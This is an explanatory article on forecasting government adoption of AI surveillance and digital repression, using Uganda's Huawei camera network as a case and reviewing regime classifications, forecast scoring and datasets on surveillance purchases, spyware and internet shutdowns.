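# Forecasting Which Governments Will Adopt AI-Enabled Population Control

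## What is AI-enabled population control, and how is a forecast of it judged?

AI-enabled population control is a government's use of artificial intelligence (AI) to monitor, sort or restrain its inhabitants in order to keep political control. The term does not refer to limiting births. Governments usually do this through AI surveillance, in which software automatically recognises faces, behaviour, speech or text, though many buyers use the same software for ordinary policing. AI surveillance can also serve digital repression, which is the use of digital tools, with or without AI, to deter, punish or silence opponents. Researchers have tried to forecast which governments will adopt AI-enabled population control. Their accuracy depends a good deal on what exactly they forecast, as the case of Uganda shows.

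### One camera network, four outcomes

President Yoweri Museveni has governed Uganda since 1986. In 2018, after unidentified people on motorcycles had killed several prominent figures, he announced a nine-point security plan. The next year his government bought $126 million worth of cameras from the Chinese company Huawei, according to Human Rights Watch's *Uganda* (2023). Huawei sells such networks to cities or police forces as a "safe city" package of cameras, sensors and a command centre. The government had a clear policing reason for the purchase, because police had recorded 4,497 homicides in 2018, nearly double the number five years earlier, according to BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019). Opposition leaders expected the police to use the cameras' face recognition on demonstrators before the 2021 election.

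**Deployment** is harder to establish. Police installed 3,233 cameras around Kampala, the capital, and 2,446 elsewhere. In March 2022 local media reported that four in ten of the Kampala cameras were not working. The police replied that road works had affected 450 of 5,709 cameras nationwide and that the network was running at 98%, according to Nile Post's *CCTV cameras are working well, police dismisses malfunctioning reports* (2022). A parliamentary committee, however, found a "massive malfunction of some cameras", and repairs needed at least 187 billion shillings, according to Daily Monitor's *Mega CCTV project called into question*. An unnamed source told the newspaper that the Kampala cameras lacked memory cards, so power cuts left gaps in the footage, and that one police region had a single technician for more than 600 km of cable. There is a similar dispute over a later system that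 puts a tracking device in every vehicle. In October 2026 two ministers gave conflicting accounts of whether it works, according to The Independent Uganda's *Katumba, Otafiire disagree over functionality of ITMS tracking system* (2026).

Evidence of **use against opponents** comes mostly from the Ugandan police. In August 2019 their spokesman denied that they were monitoring opposition figures with Huawei's technology, according to Fierce Sensors' *Uganda confirms its use of Huawei facial recognition technology*. In November 2020 the arrest of two presidential candidates set off protests in which more than 50 people died. Police then confirmed that the cameras had helped them find some of the at least 836 suspects they had arrested, according to the AI Incident Database's *Uganda is using Huawei’s facial recognition tech to crack down on dissent* (2020). It is unclear from this how many arrests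 relied on a face match and how many on a number plate or an informer. Later accounts were less precise. Biometric Update's *Ugandan police accused of using facial recognition system to fuel rights abuses* says the police used the system to "track, arrest and torture" protesters, which conflates what the cameras did with what officers did afterwards. Police also use the network against ordinary crime. Kyakulumbye, Waiswa and colleagues, in *Effect of Police Closed Circuit Television Surveillance on Urban Crime and Violence*, report more convictions and recovered vehicles in the areas that had cameras, based partly on the police's own reports.

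The last outcome is the **effect on the ruler's hold on power**. Researchers call a fall in the chance that a ruler or ruling group loses power *entrenchment*. They often measure it through the hazard rate, which here is the probability that a ruler still in power loses it in a given year. In January 2026 Museveni won a seventh term in Uganda, with 72% of the vote to 25% for the opposition leader Bobi Wine, according to allAfrica's *East Africa* (2026). The opposition rejected the result. The result doesn't show how much the cameras helped Museveni, who had already held office for 33 years when he bought them. His government also cut off the internet before the vote, and the army has been seizing critics and holding them incommunicado, according to Human Rights Watch's *Uganda* (2026). Measuring the cameras' effect would require a comparison with what would have happened in Uganda without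 them or, failing that, with similar countries that did not buy them.

There are four things to forecast, and a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government has a 50% chance of buying a face-recognition network, a 60% chance of getting it to work if it buys one, a 40% chance of using a working network on opponents, and a 20% chance of prolonging its rule through such use. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 2.4%, which excludes other ways the government might prolong its rule. Someone who takes "50% likely to buy" to mean "50% likely to prolong its rule this way" overestimates the chance by a factor of about twenty.

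Writers on the subject often make this jump. Olvera (2024), in *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere*, notes that by a 2019 count 56 of 176 countries used AI in some capacity to keep their cities "safe", and concludes that the spread of AI surveillance has already given governments tools that entrench non-democracy. But the count comes from an index that does not separate lawful from unlawful use, as the Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology* states. Olvera also concedes that the statistics alone cannot show whether the purchases speed up democratic decline or follow from it. Tony Roberts, who co-wrote a study of smart-city surveillance in Africa, argues in Global Issues' *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) that unregulated surveillance has a chilling effect on protest. He may well be right, but showing a chilling effect requires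 evidence about people who stayed at home, which a count of cameras does not provide.

### What AI adds to older surveillance

The Stasi, East Germany's security service, watched a whole society from 1950 to 1990 without AI, using human staff and informers. Software mainly lowers the cost of such surveillance.

Face-recognition software identifies people by finding a face in a video frame, turning it into a string of numbers, and comparing that string with those of people on a watchlist. If two strings are similar enough, it alerts an operator. A related technique, re-identification, follows one person from camera to camera. Software can compare a crowd of 100,000 with a list of thousands in moments, which no officer could do. Larger crowds also produce more errors. If the software wrongly flags one passer-by in a thousand, a crowd of 100,000 yields about 100 false alerts, even if only ten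 wanted people are in it.

AI also saves a lot of labor in monitoring text. Keyword filters catch banned words but miss nicknames and jokes, so people have to read the rest. Language software can sort messages by meaning and detect a plan to gather even when the word "protest" never appears. The Ugandan system reportedly monitors social media as well as streets.

The economist Martin Beraja told Olvera that AI surveillance gives a poor government the deterrent force of a patrol without the cost of paying and managing one. He added that such governments may come to look less violent, because they deter unrest before it starts. Uganda had not reached this point in 2020. By Museveni's own account, its camera network had 522 operators, or one for every six to eleven cameras. Hong Kong is automating more of its surveillance by equipping its camera network with software that recognises faces, monitors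 crowds and reads number plates, according to CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026).

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, is more sceptical about what these systems can do at present. He interviewed staff at security agencies around the world and found that agencies often overstate their systems' power, and that rival departments fail to share the data the software needs. As a result, many purchases deliver less than vendors promised. But even a failed deployment can have a political effect, because people may stay at home if they believe a broken camera can recognise them.

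### Why internet shutdowns belong in the picture

An internet shutdown is a deliberate cut, slowdown or platform block that stops people in a place from communicating online. It needs no AI, because a regulator can order network operators to stop service. Uganda's government shut down the internet two days before the January 2026 vote, saying it wanted to prevent misinformation and incitement. Reuters' *Uganda partially restores internet after ageing president wins seventh term* (2026) reports that the government restored service late on the Saturday after the vote, but kept social media blocked. Arab News' *Uganda partially restores internet after president wins 7th term* (2026) reports that election observers complained the shutdown had created mistrust of the vote.

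Shutdowns matter here because they are the best-documented form of digital repression. Millions of people notice one at once, engineers abroad can measure it, and researchers can date its start and end. Forecasts of shutdowns can therefore be checked against clear yes-or-no outcomes, many times and in many countries. By contrast, outsiders know that the police used face recognition in the arrests of November 2020 only because the police admitted it. If researchers could not predict even shutdowns, there would be little reason to trust their predictions about cameras. Success would be weaker evidence about camera forecasts, because a shutdown takes one order and a few hours, while a working camera network takes years, money and technicians, so the two may well have different predictors.

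### How researchers classify governments

Nearly every forecast in this field starts from regime type, the kind of government a country has. The most common classification comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. The definitions below follow Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data*, and the counts come from *Democracy Report 2026* by Nord, Altman and colleagues.

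| Regime type | What citizens have | Countries in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multi-party election for the head of government, or none for the legislature | 35 |
| Electoral autocracy | Multi-party elections, but without the freedoms that make them fair | 57 |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multi-party elections | 56 |
| Liberal democracy | The same, plus equality before the law and courts and a legislature that constrain the government | 31 |

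V-Dem classifies Uganda as an electoral autocracy. It bases its classifications on detailed questions about things like election fraud, typically answered by about five experts per topic in each country. The experts also rate imaginary countries so that V-Dem can tell how strictly each expert scores. A statistical model then combines the answers into scores between 0 and 1, with a margin of uncertainty. V-Dem assigns countries to its four regime types largely by comparing these scores with fixed cutoffs.

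The cut-offs can turn a small change in score into a change of regime type. In one version of the data, Zambia counted as an electoral autocracy through 2004, with a score of 0.49, and became an electoral democracy in 2005 after barely crossing 0.5. For 2025, Nord and colleagues place 21 countries in a grey zone around the line between autocracy and democracy, so the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the cut-offs arbitrary in a commentary printed with the report. A forecaster can avoid part of the problem by using the underlying scores. But the scores include freedom of expression, so a government that censors the internet may lose points for doing so. To predict a shutdown, a forecaster has to use the score from the year before, because the same year's score may partly reflect the shutdown itself.

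The older measure is Polity, which researchers at the Center for Systemic Peace in Virginia maintain. It scores each country from -10, a hereditary monarchy, to 10, a consolidated democracy. The suggested bands are -10 to -6 for an autocracy, -5 to 5 for a mixed regime or "anocracy", and 6 to 10 for a democracy. The data begin in 1800, so they are useful for long histories. They end in 2018, and Polity's funder withdrew in early 2020, according to the Center for Systemic Peace's *The Polity Project*. Polity therefore covers the years before a purchase like Uganda's in 2019 but not the years after it.

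The Carnegie Endowment's index uses the same four labels as V-Dem but assigns them by averaging V-Dem's score with those of two other organisations, so a country's label may differ between the two datasets.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster usually begins with a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a group of comparable cases, called the reference class. Choosing the class takes judgement. For Uganda in 2019, it might have been every government that had bought a safe-city system, only the electoral autocracies among them, or only those with an election due. A narrower class resembles Uganda more closely but contains fewer cases, so its base rate is less reliable. The forecaster then adjusts for predictors, which are facts known beforehand that change the probability of the outcome. An approaching election could be a predictor even if it does not cause the outcome.

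Suppose ten governments have bought face-recognition cameras, and two forecasters estimate the probability that each government will use them on protesters within three years. Forecaster A has studied each country closely. Forecaster B knows only that about a fifth of earlier buyers used the cameras this way, and gives 20% for every country. Countries 1 and 3 end up using them on protesters. The numbers are invented.

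| Country | Used on protesters? | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | A, minus 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90% | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | No | 85% | 20% | 35% |
| 3 | Yes | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| 4 | No | 75% | 20% | 25% |
| 5 | No | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| 6 | No | 65% | 20% | 15% |
| 7 | No | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| 8 | No | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| 9 | No | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| 10 | No | 55% | 20% | 5% |
| **Average** | **20%** | **70%** | **20%** | **20%** |
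| **AUC** | | **0.94** | **0.50** | **0.94** |
| **Brier score** | | **0.36** | **0.16** | **0.11** |

AUC (short for "area under the curve") is the chance that a forecaster ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Two positive and eight negative countries make 16 pairs. A ranks the positive country higher in every pair except one, where she places country 2 above country 3, so her AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94. B ties every pair, and a tie counts as half, so B's AUC is 0.5.

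Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about one in five of them happens. B is well calibrated, but A expected seven of the ten governments to use the cameras against protesters, and two did.

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, and lower is better. For country 2, A forecast 0.85 and the outcome was 0, so her penalty is 0.85 squared, or 0.72. Over all ten countries she averages 0.36, worse than B's 0.16, although B does not distinguish between countries. A is more useful to a charity with money to protect journalists in three countries, because her top three include both countries where the outcome was 1. B is more useful to an official who needs to know whether the risk is nearer 20% or 70%.

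A's error is easier to fix than B's. Subtracting 50 points from each of her forecasts keeps the ranking the same and lowers her Brier score to 0.11, better than B's. But whoever makes that correction has already seen the outcomes. It counts only if it comes from earlier cases and then works on new ones. An out-of-sample test checks this by trying a model on cases, ideally later ones, that its builders did not use. The test is needed because a model with enough predictors can fit almost any past data, picking up coincidences along with real patterns. If researchers build a model on shutdowns up to 2019, they should judge it by its forecasts for 2020 onward.

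A score can mislead when it is based on few cases or when the outcome is rare. If country 10, rather than country 3, had turned its cameras on protesters, A's AUC would have dropped from 0.94 to 0.5. And if an outcome occurs in two countries in a hundred each year, a forecaster who always says "never" earns a Brier score of 0.02, which looks excellent even though the forecast is useless. A Brier score is informative only when compared with the score that forecasting the base rate would earn.

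## What do the datasets count, and what do they miss?

No dataset counts AI-enabled population control directly. Researchers instead count related things: publicly documented purchases, experts' impressions of a country, and internet interruptions. Their counting rules affect what a forecaster finds, including which governments look like the heaviest users.

### Purchases that left a trace

Most work on purchases builds on the Carnegie Endowment's AI Global Surveillance Index. For the first edition, Feldstein (2019), in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, searched news reports, company documents, academic articles and other public material on 176 countries. He looked for safe-city platforms, face recognition and "smart policing", which is software that analyses data to direct police work. Each country has one row, and the main entry is a yes or no, so a country with a few AI-equipped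 cameras in one town counts the same as one with a national network. Feldstein chose a yes or no because he had so little information on how governments used the tools that scoring intensity would have introduced considerable bias of his own.

Feldstein's index lists 75 countries as using AI surveillance: 51% of liberal democracies, 41% of electoral democracies, 41% of electoral autocracies and 37% of closed autocracies. These percentages reflect documented use, so they don't establish that liberal democracies are the most likely to adopt it. A country enters the index only if somebody published evidence and Feldstein's team, one full-time researcher with volunteers, found it. The team counted blogs and minor websites only when other sources backed them up. Feldstein left out at least eight countries, including Belarus, Hungary and Turkmenistan, where he found signs of AI surveillance but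 could not verify them.

The share of countries in the index is therefore the share that adopted, multiplied by the share of adopters that a search like this detects. Suppose, using invented rates, that 80% of liberal democracies and 80% of closed autocracies had adopted AI surveillance by 2019, and that Carnegie's search detected 64% of the adopters among the liberal democracies but only 46% among the closed autocracies. The index would show 51% for liberal democracies (0.80 × 0.64) and 37% for closed autocracies (0.80 × 0.46), which are Carnegie's published figures, even though adoption in the example is equal. If the search had detected only 40% of adopters among the closed autocracies, the same 37% would mean that about 92% of them had adopted, compared with 80% of liberal democracies.

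These detection rates are not estimates, but detection is plausibly higher in democracies, which tend to have more reporters, auditors and opposition politicians who ask what the police have bought. Feldstein was struck by how many of the safe-city case studies on Huawei's website came from Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. However, Western newspapers, which his method ranks as the most reliable sources, take a special interest in Chinese sales to dictators, which would raise detection in autocracies. A second, independent search could help measure detection. If it found 50 adopters among closed autocracies and only 25 of them were on Carnegie's list, Carnegie's detection rate for that group would be about half.

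The index can also err by including too much. Thailand's technology minister once boasted about a smart city in Phuket that, according to an expert Feldstein interviewed, turned out to consist of free Wi-Fi for tourists. Because the index records a yes when a system's presence is documented, a network full of broken cameras, like the one the Ugandan parliamentary committee described, still counts.

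Comparisons over time are even less reliable. *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) counts 97 adopters among 179 countries, up from 75 in 2019. But the update also added social media surveillance as a category, so the increase combines new purchases with a wider definition and three more years of published evidence. The regime labels changed too. *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein) classifies the 2022 adopters by V-Dem's classes alone, instead of the three-way average used in 2019, so a country could change type between editions without any change in its politics.

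A similar problem affects the 2019 report's comparison with an earlier Freedom House count. Freedom House had found 18 of 65 countries using Chinese AI surveillance technology in the year to May 2018. A year later, Feldstein found 47 of the same 65 and described this as a rise. Some of the increase may be real, but he had run a different search, and a few of his sources dated back to 2012.

### From countries to deals

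*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, records individual deals, because a yes or no per country doesn't show who sold what to whom and when. The researchers could confirm only 313 of the 1,300 items in Carnegie's bibliography as references to an actual trade deal. They then searched the websites and press coverage of every firm in the Carnegie report, and after that of 2,878 surveillance companies on a list from Capital IQ, a financial database. Software extracted the buyer's country, the seller and the year, and a research assistant checked each entry. The resulting dataset has 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing countries.

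To check the software, the team read 206 Google sources that the software had rejected and found only two real deals. So it rarely threw away a published deal, at least for a company like Google, but this check can't find deals that nobody published. American firms might well keep quiet about sales to autocracies, so the team reran its comparisons of China with the rest of the world without US exports and got very similar results. This eases the concern about American sellers, but not about buyers who require every seller to keep their deals secret.

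The bigger omission is domestic purchases, because the datasets record only trade. China's police can equip a whole province with Chinese cameras without adding a deal to the data. China does appear as an importer when the seller is foreign, as when the German company Bosch supplied security equipment for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao. The data also include sales to private companies, on the reasoning that many of them are government subcontractors. A deal can be Huawei's safe city in Laos, security equipment for a bridge, or software that helped Brazil's federal police against a drug smuggler.

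Spyware, which secretly takes over a phone and copies what is on it, needs no AI, but it is a common tool of digital repression. *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (Feldstein and Kot, 2023) lists 74 governments that bought spyware or digital forensics tools between 2011 and 2023. Forensics tools extract data from a phone that officers have in their hands. An earlier version, *Commercial Spyware Global Inventory* (Feldstein, 2020), lists 65 governments, with one row per country, and asks specifically about use against people at home. The 2023 version drops that condition, adds forensics and has one row per event, so the increase from 65 to 74 is not a growth rate.

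Of the 74 governments, 44 are autocracies and 30 are democracies, the reverse of the pattern in the camera data. The difference may well be real, but it may also reflect how spyware is discovered. Researchers at the Citizen Lab, a Canadian group, found two kinds of it on the phone of Ayman Nour, an Egyptian opposition politician. Nobody has a similar reason to look for a court-approved tap on a drug dealer's phone. Leaks also affect the count. In 2015 hackers released 400 gigabytes of files from the Italian vendor Hacking Team, which made its customers far easier to identify than its competitors'. Feldstein and Kot also exclude hacking by governments' own agencies, such as the US National Security Agency, so the most capable states look less active than they are. And the United States counts as one government, although more than 2,000 of its law enforcement agencies have bought forensics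 tools.

### What experts report

A survey can cover government practices that were never publicly announced. The Digital Society Project, which Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues (2026) describe in their *Digital Society Survey Codebook*, surveys V-Dem's network of country experts. Each row covers one country in one year, from 2000 to 2025. The experts, most of them citizens or residents of the country, answer questions such as how often the government shuts down the internet. Separate questions ask whether a government could shut down the internet and whether it does, so a forecaster can use the first to predict the second. The survey also covers social media monitoring and arrests for political content, but has no question about cameras or face recognition.

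V-Dem combines the experts' answers into a score, as it does for regime types. When few experts answer, which happens mostly in small countries, one expert joining or leaving can change the score more than events in the country do. Mechkova and colleagues strongly advise against using scores that rest on three or fewer experts. Scores from more experts also shift a little with each release, so a forecaster who builds a model on one release and tests it on the next will see some changes that never happened. Hindsight can also distort the scores. Experts scored the years before 2018 retroactively, and someone who remembers a crackdown in 2016 may judge 2014 more harshly. A model could then seem to predict the crackdown from a score that the crackdown had influenced.

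Freedom House, a US organisation that monitors political freedom, uses fewer people per country in its yearly *Freedom on the Net*. According to *Is remote measurement a better assessment of internet censorship than expert analysis?* (Fletcher and Hayes-Birchler, 2023), Freedom House trains one expert or organisation for each country. Each answers more than 100 questions, and they then meet to make their ratings comparable. *Freedom on the Net* covered 65 countries a year from 2015 to 2020 and records, as a yes or no, whether the authorities disrupted the internet. The 2018 edition covered June 2017 to May 2018 rather than a calendar year. On that schedule, Uganda's shutdown of January 2026 falls in the same edition as events from the previous summer. Anyone who merges the data with calendar-year predictors, such as election dates, has to line up the months first.

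### What counts as one shutdown

Shutdowns are harder to hide, but counting them still requires deciding where one ends and the next begins. The digital rights group Access Now keeps a list of shutdowns from 2016 to 2025 for the #KeepItOn coalition. Its staff combine network measurements, news, government orders and first-hand accounts, and add a case if it lasted more than an hour and they can attribute it to a deliberate act. Each row should correspond roughly to one decision by someone in power.

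Under this rule, Rosson and Anthonio's *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* counts six shutdowns for exams in Iraq in 2025, one for each exam period, although the authorities cut the internet nationwide 36 times and in the Kurdistan region another 16 times to stop cheating. A government that improvises during protests gets a new row for each order. Togo has a single row for 2025, although its government blocked Facebook, YouTube, Telegram and other services, some for as long as three months, and slowed the internet from 9 a.m. to midnight every day for more than two months. The United States also has a single row, for the brief suspension of TikTok in January 2025, and Lithuania has one for blocks that enforced sanctions. A model that uses only whether a country had a shutdown that year would treat Togo, the United States and Lithuania identically.

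Access Now counts a shutdown again in each calendar year it continues. Seventy-five shutdowns in its 2025 data continued into 2026, so the 2026 list started with 75 entries before any government had ordered a new one. The country column names the place where people lost access, which in 2025 was not always the place where someone gave the order. The Central African Republic's only entry is a side effect of a shutdown in Cameroon, which carries its internet traffic. Thai or Chinese authorities ordered some of the 95 shutdowns listed for Myanmar, and groups fighting the Myanmar military ordered others. Separate columns record who gave the order, and a forecaster of government behaviour should use those instead.

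The totals also change after publication. Access Now first reported 296 shutdowns for 2024 and now gives 304, because it adds cases that come to light later. Its first figure for 2025 is 313, which is 6% higher than the original 2024 total and 3% higher than the revised one. The first comparison is fairer, since researchers had about the same amount of time to find cases for both figures.

A country's openness affects these records too. India had 65 entries in 2025, and court rulings there require the authorities to publish shutdown orders. Access Now believes that Myanmar's military has probably imposed hundreds of local shutdowns that nobody could document. China had two entries, partly because reporting shutdowns is very dangerous for activists there, and partly because permanent censorship gives the government less need for them. Shutdown counts can mislead as a measure of digital repression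 in general, because governments with the most complete control may need the fewest shutdowns.

The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes open access to the internet, runs a narrower tracker called Pulse. Its staff watch for sudden drops in connectivity, using Google's traffic data and IODA, an automated outage monitor. They add an entry only when reputable news reports or published orders confirm that someone cut access on purpose, according to the Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdowns*. Its *Internet Shutdowns* lists 96 shutdowns in 14 countries from January 2025 to January 2026, while the #KeepItOn list has 313 in 52 countries for 2025. Even without its 94 platform blocks, the #KeepItOn total would be more than twice as large. Because Pulse requires published confirmation, it probably captures a larger share of shutdowns in countries that publish orders. India accounts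 for nearly half of the 916 events since 2019 in the Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025*, but for about a fifth of the #KeepItOn total in 2025.

IODA records outages whatever their cause, so a person has to judge which ones are shutdowns. Connectivity in Cameroon fell for 17 hours on 23 October 2025, while votes from the country's disputed election were still being counted. Two telecoms companies blamed a fault where an undersea cable comes ashore. Rosson and Anthonio counted the outage as a shutdown, arguing that the quick recovery suggested tampering. They may be right, but another careful researcher could have left it out.

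| Dataset | One row | Years covered | Latest update |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Global Surveillance Index (Feldstein) | A country | 2012–2022, mostly from 2017 | March 2022 |
| Surveillance AI trade (Beraja and colleagues) | Exporter, importer and year | 2008–2021 | Deals end in 2021 |
| Spyware inventory (Feldstein and Kot) | A purchase or use | 2011–2023 | March 2023 |
| Digital Society survey (Mechkova and colleagues) | A country in a year | 2000–2025 | March 2026 |
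| *Freedom on the Net* (Freedom House) | A country in a year, June to May | Yearly editions | Yearly |
| #KeepItOn (Access Now) | A shutdown decision | 2016–2025 | March 2026 |
| Pulse (Internet Society) | A shutdown | 2019 onward | Continuous |

The purchase data end between 2021 and early 2023, so they contain little or nothing about surveillance built on recent language models. The shutdown data and the expert survey run through 2025.

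### Three base rates for the same countries

Fletcher and Hayes-Birchler compared how three of these sources recorded government internet shutdowns. They used 325 country-years (one country in one year) from 2016 to 2020 that all three covered, and compared blocks of single platforms separately. Adding up their categories gives a different base rate of shutdowns for each source.

| Source | Country-years with a shutdown, out of 325 | Share |
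|---|---|---|
| Access Now | 58 | 18% |
| Freedom House | 88 | 27% |
| V-Dem's experts | 141 | 43% |

The three sources agreed on 64% of country-years, but mostly on those in which none of them reported a shutdown. At least one source reported a shutdown in 160 country-years, and all three did in only 43 of those. A forecaster who learned from V-Dem's expert scores and gave every country-year a 43% chance of a shutdown would be well calibrated against V-Dem's data, but the same forecasts would look far too high against Access Now's list.

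Fletcher and Hayes-Birchler think Access Now has the fewest false alarms. It publishes its evidence, and in 54 of its 58 positive country-years at least one of the expert sources agreed. However, the experts could have read Access Now's reports before answering, which weakens that support.

V-Dem's experts were alone in reporting a shutdown in 63 country-years, partly because of the scale they used. The comparison treats any answer other than "never or almost never" as a shutdown, and survey respondents tend to avoid the ends of a scale, so an expert with no particular incident in mind may still choose "rarely". When the researchers counted "rarely" as no shutdown, agreement rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across their comparisons. But some of the 63 are probably real shutdowns that nobody could document, because the researchers found that expert sources miss fewer cases in very repressive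 states, particularly in the Middle East and Central Asia. For those countries, absence from Access Now's list is weak evidence that no shutdown happened.

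## Which governments buy AI surveillance?

Wealth and military spending predict purchases of AI surveillance better than regime type does. Democracies and autocracies both buy the technology, so Feldstein concluded in 2019 that regime type was "a poor predictor" of adoption. Adoption rates in his first index differed by at most 14 percentage points between regime types, and uneven evidence could account for much of that gap. In his 2022 update, 52 of the 97 adopters were democracies, close to their share of the world's countries, which is about half. Regime type is more useful for predicting which country a government buys from and, less certainly, when it buys.

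### Armies, swing states and the Belt and Road

Feldstein proposed military spending as a better predictor. His 2019 index included 40 of the 50 countries that spent the most on their armed forces in 2018, including France, Germany, Pakistan and Oman, but only 35 of the other 126 countries. The table compares this predictor with two others for which Feldstein gives counts, using percentages and AUCs calculated from those counts.

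| Predictor | Adopters among countries that fit | Adopters among the rest | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-50 military spender (2019 index) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 35 of 126 (28%) | 0.72 |
| "Swing state" (2022 index) | 44 of 67 (66%) | 53 of 112 (47%) | 0.59 |
| Belt and Road member (2019 index) | 36 of 86 (42%) | 39 of 90 (43%) | 0.49 |

Feldstein argues that big military spenders tend to have larger economies and better technology, and to have particular threats in mind, which would explain why they want the newest tools. He ranked countries by total spending rather than by spending as a share of the economy, so his measure partly tracks the size of the economy. It may also track how much journalists write about a country's security purchases. The spending figures are for 2018 and most of his sources date from 2017 to 2019, so some governments had bought their cameras before the year that is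 meant to predict the purchase.

Feldstein calls hybrid regimes and weak democracies "swing states," and they adopted AI surveillance more often than other countries did. A simple comparison of democracies with autocracies would hide this, because swing states fall into both groups. But Feldstein chose the 67 swing states partly by his own judgement, three years after publishing his first list of adopters, so another researcher's list might show a smaller gap.

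Members of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of lending and construction abroad, were no more likely than non-members to have AI surveillance, although Feldstein reported "considerable overlap" between the two. Membership may be more closely related to who supplies a country's technology. Feldstein counts 36 members that used AI surveillance and 36 that had technology from Chinese companies. If both counts are right, every member that used AI surveillance had some from China, compared with 27 of the 39 users outside the initiative.

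Chinese loans may be one reason some governments buy AI surveillance. Feldstein found that Chinese sales pitches often came with cheap credit, which mattered most in countries such as Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan that might not otherwise have bought the technology. Mauritius took long-term financing from the Chinese government on condition that it hire Chinese firms, and then chose Huawei to build its safe city.

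Feldstein gives examples rather than counts for two more drivers, security threats and rivalry between countries. India, Pakistan, Iraq and Kenya all face terrorism, insurgency or large inflows of refugees, which alone gives them reason to invest in surveillance. Rivalry may matter because when one country buys cheap Chinese equipment, its rival may turn to the same supplier to catch up, an idea Feldstein takes from the political scientist Akin Unver. Weak infrastructure holds purchases back. Fewer than a quarter of the countries in sub-Saharan Africa were adopters in 2019, which Feldstein thought was probably because so few people there had internet access.

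### Are autocracies especially keen on surveillance?

Richer countries buy more in general, so the number of deals alone cannot show whether a government's politics led it to buy surveillance. In the trade data that Beraja and colleagues collected for 2008 to 2021, the average mature democracy made 18.2 deals to import surveillance AI, compared with 8.5 for the average autocracy or weak democracy. The typical mature democracy also had about three times the GDP of the typical country in the other group.

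Beraja and colleagues call a country a mature democracy if it scores 7 or more on the Polity scale, one point above the cutoff Polity suggests. They put all other countries into a single group, from hereditary monarchies to countries that hold competitive elections but score below 7. If hybrid regimes behave differently from closed autocracies, as Feldstein's swing states suggest, combining them hides the difference.

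To separate an appetite for surveillance from an appetite for technology in general, they compared surveillance AI with other advanced goods. They started from ten technologies that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had called frontier technologies, among them drones, robotics and genomics. They then matched these to 16 product categories in the United Nations trade statistics. Each of the 402,300 rows in their analysis combines an exporting country, an importing country and a technology, and the outcome is 1 if the two countries traded that technology at all and 0 if they did not. They fitted this equation:

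trade link = *a* + *b* × (importer is an autocracy or weak democracy) + *c* × (technology is surveillance AI) + *d* × (both are true) + controls

The basic controls are both countries' GDP and the distance between them. Each coefficient is a difference in probability with the controls held equal. The coefficient *b* is the gap between the two groups of importers for ordinary frontier technology, and *d* is how much that gap changes for surveillance AI. The gap for surveillance AI is therefore *b* + *d*.

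Beraja and colleagues estimated *b* at -0.038, so autocracies and weak democracies are 3.8 percentage points less likely to import an ordinary frontier technology from a given country. They estimated *d* at +0.033. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance, is 0.006 for *b* and 0.007 for *d*. Researchers usually call an estimate statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error, and both estimates are more than four times theirs. But their sum is -0.005, or half a percentage point, and it stays close to zero when the researchers add other controls one set at a time.

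| Controls | Gap for other frontier technology (*b*) | Change for surveillance AI (*d*) | Gap for surveillance AI (*b* + *d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP and distance | -0.038 | +0.033 | -0.005 |
| Also borders, trade agreements, colonial ties | -0.036 | +0.031 | -0.005 |
| Also language, legal system, religion | -0.037 | +0.031 | -0.006 |
| Also landlocked or island position | -0.026 | +0.024 | -0.002 |

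At equal GDP and distance, autocracies and weak democracies are about as likely as mature democracies to import surveillance AI, which agrees with Feldstein's view that regime type predicts adoption poorly. Beraja and colleagues summarise the result by writing that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import it, but this is true only relative to their other high-tech imports. The +0.033 supports a claim about these governments' priorities, which is that they buy fewer high-tech goods overall but hardly cut back on surveillance.

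The published table gives no standard error for the sum, so a small gap in either direction is possible. The data on the two kinds of technology also come from different sources. Customs offices report trade in robots and drones, while the surveillance data include only published deals. If autocracies keep more of their deals secret, the surveillance data understate how much they buy relative to other governments.

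### Whom they buy from

Regime type matters when it comes to the supplier. Between 2008 and 2021, China sold surveillance AI to 83 countries and the United States to 57, although China made only slightly more deals, 238 to 211. Beraja and colleagues found that, after controlling for GDP and distance, China is no more likely than other exporters to sell other frontier technologies, but has a relative advantage of 47 percentage points in surveillance AI. The United States is second, more than ten points behind.

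Among China's exports, the importer's politics made almost no difference for frontier technologies other than surveillance AI (-0.004). For surveillance AI, autocracies and weak democracies were 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to be customers, relative to those other technologies (0.222, standard error 0.103). With other sets of controls, the estimate ranges from 0.223 to 0.266. The same estimate for American exports is indistinguishable from zero (-0.015, standard error 0.077). In a model that includes both exporters, China's tilt toward autocracies and weak democracies exceeded America's by 32 percentage points (standard error 10).

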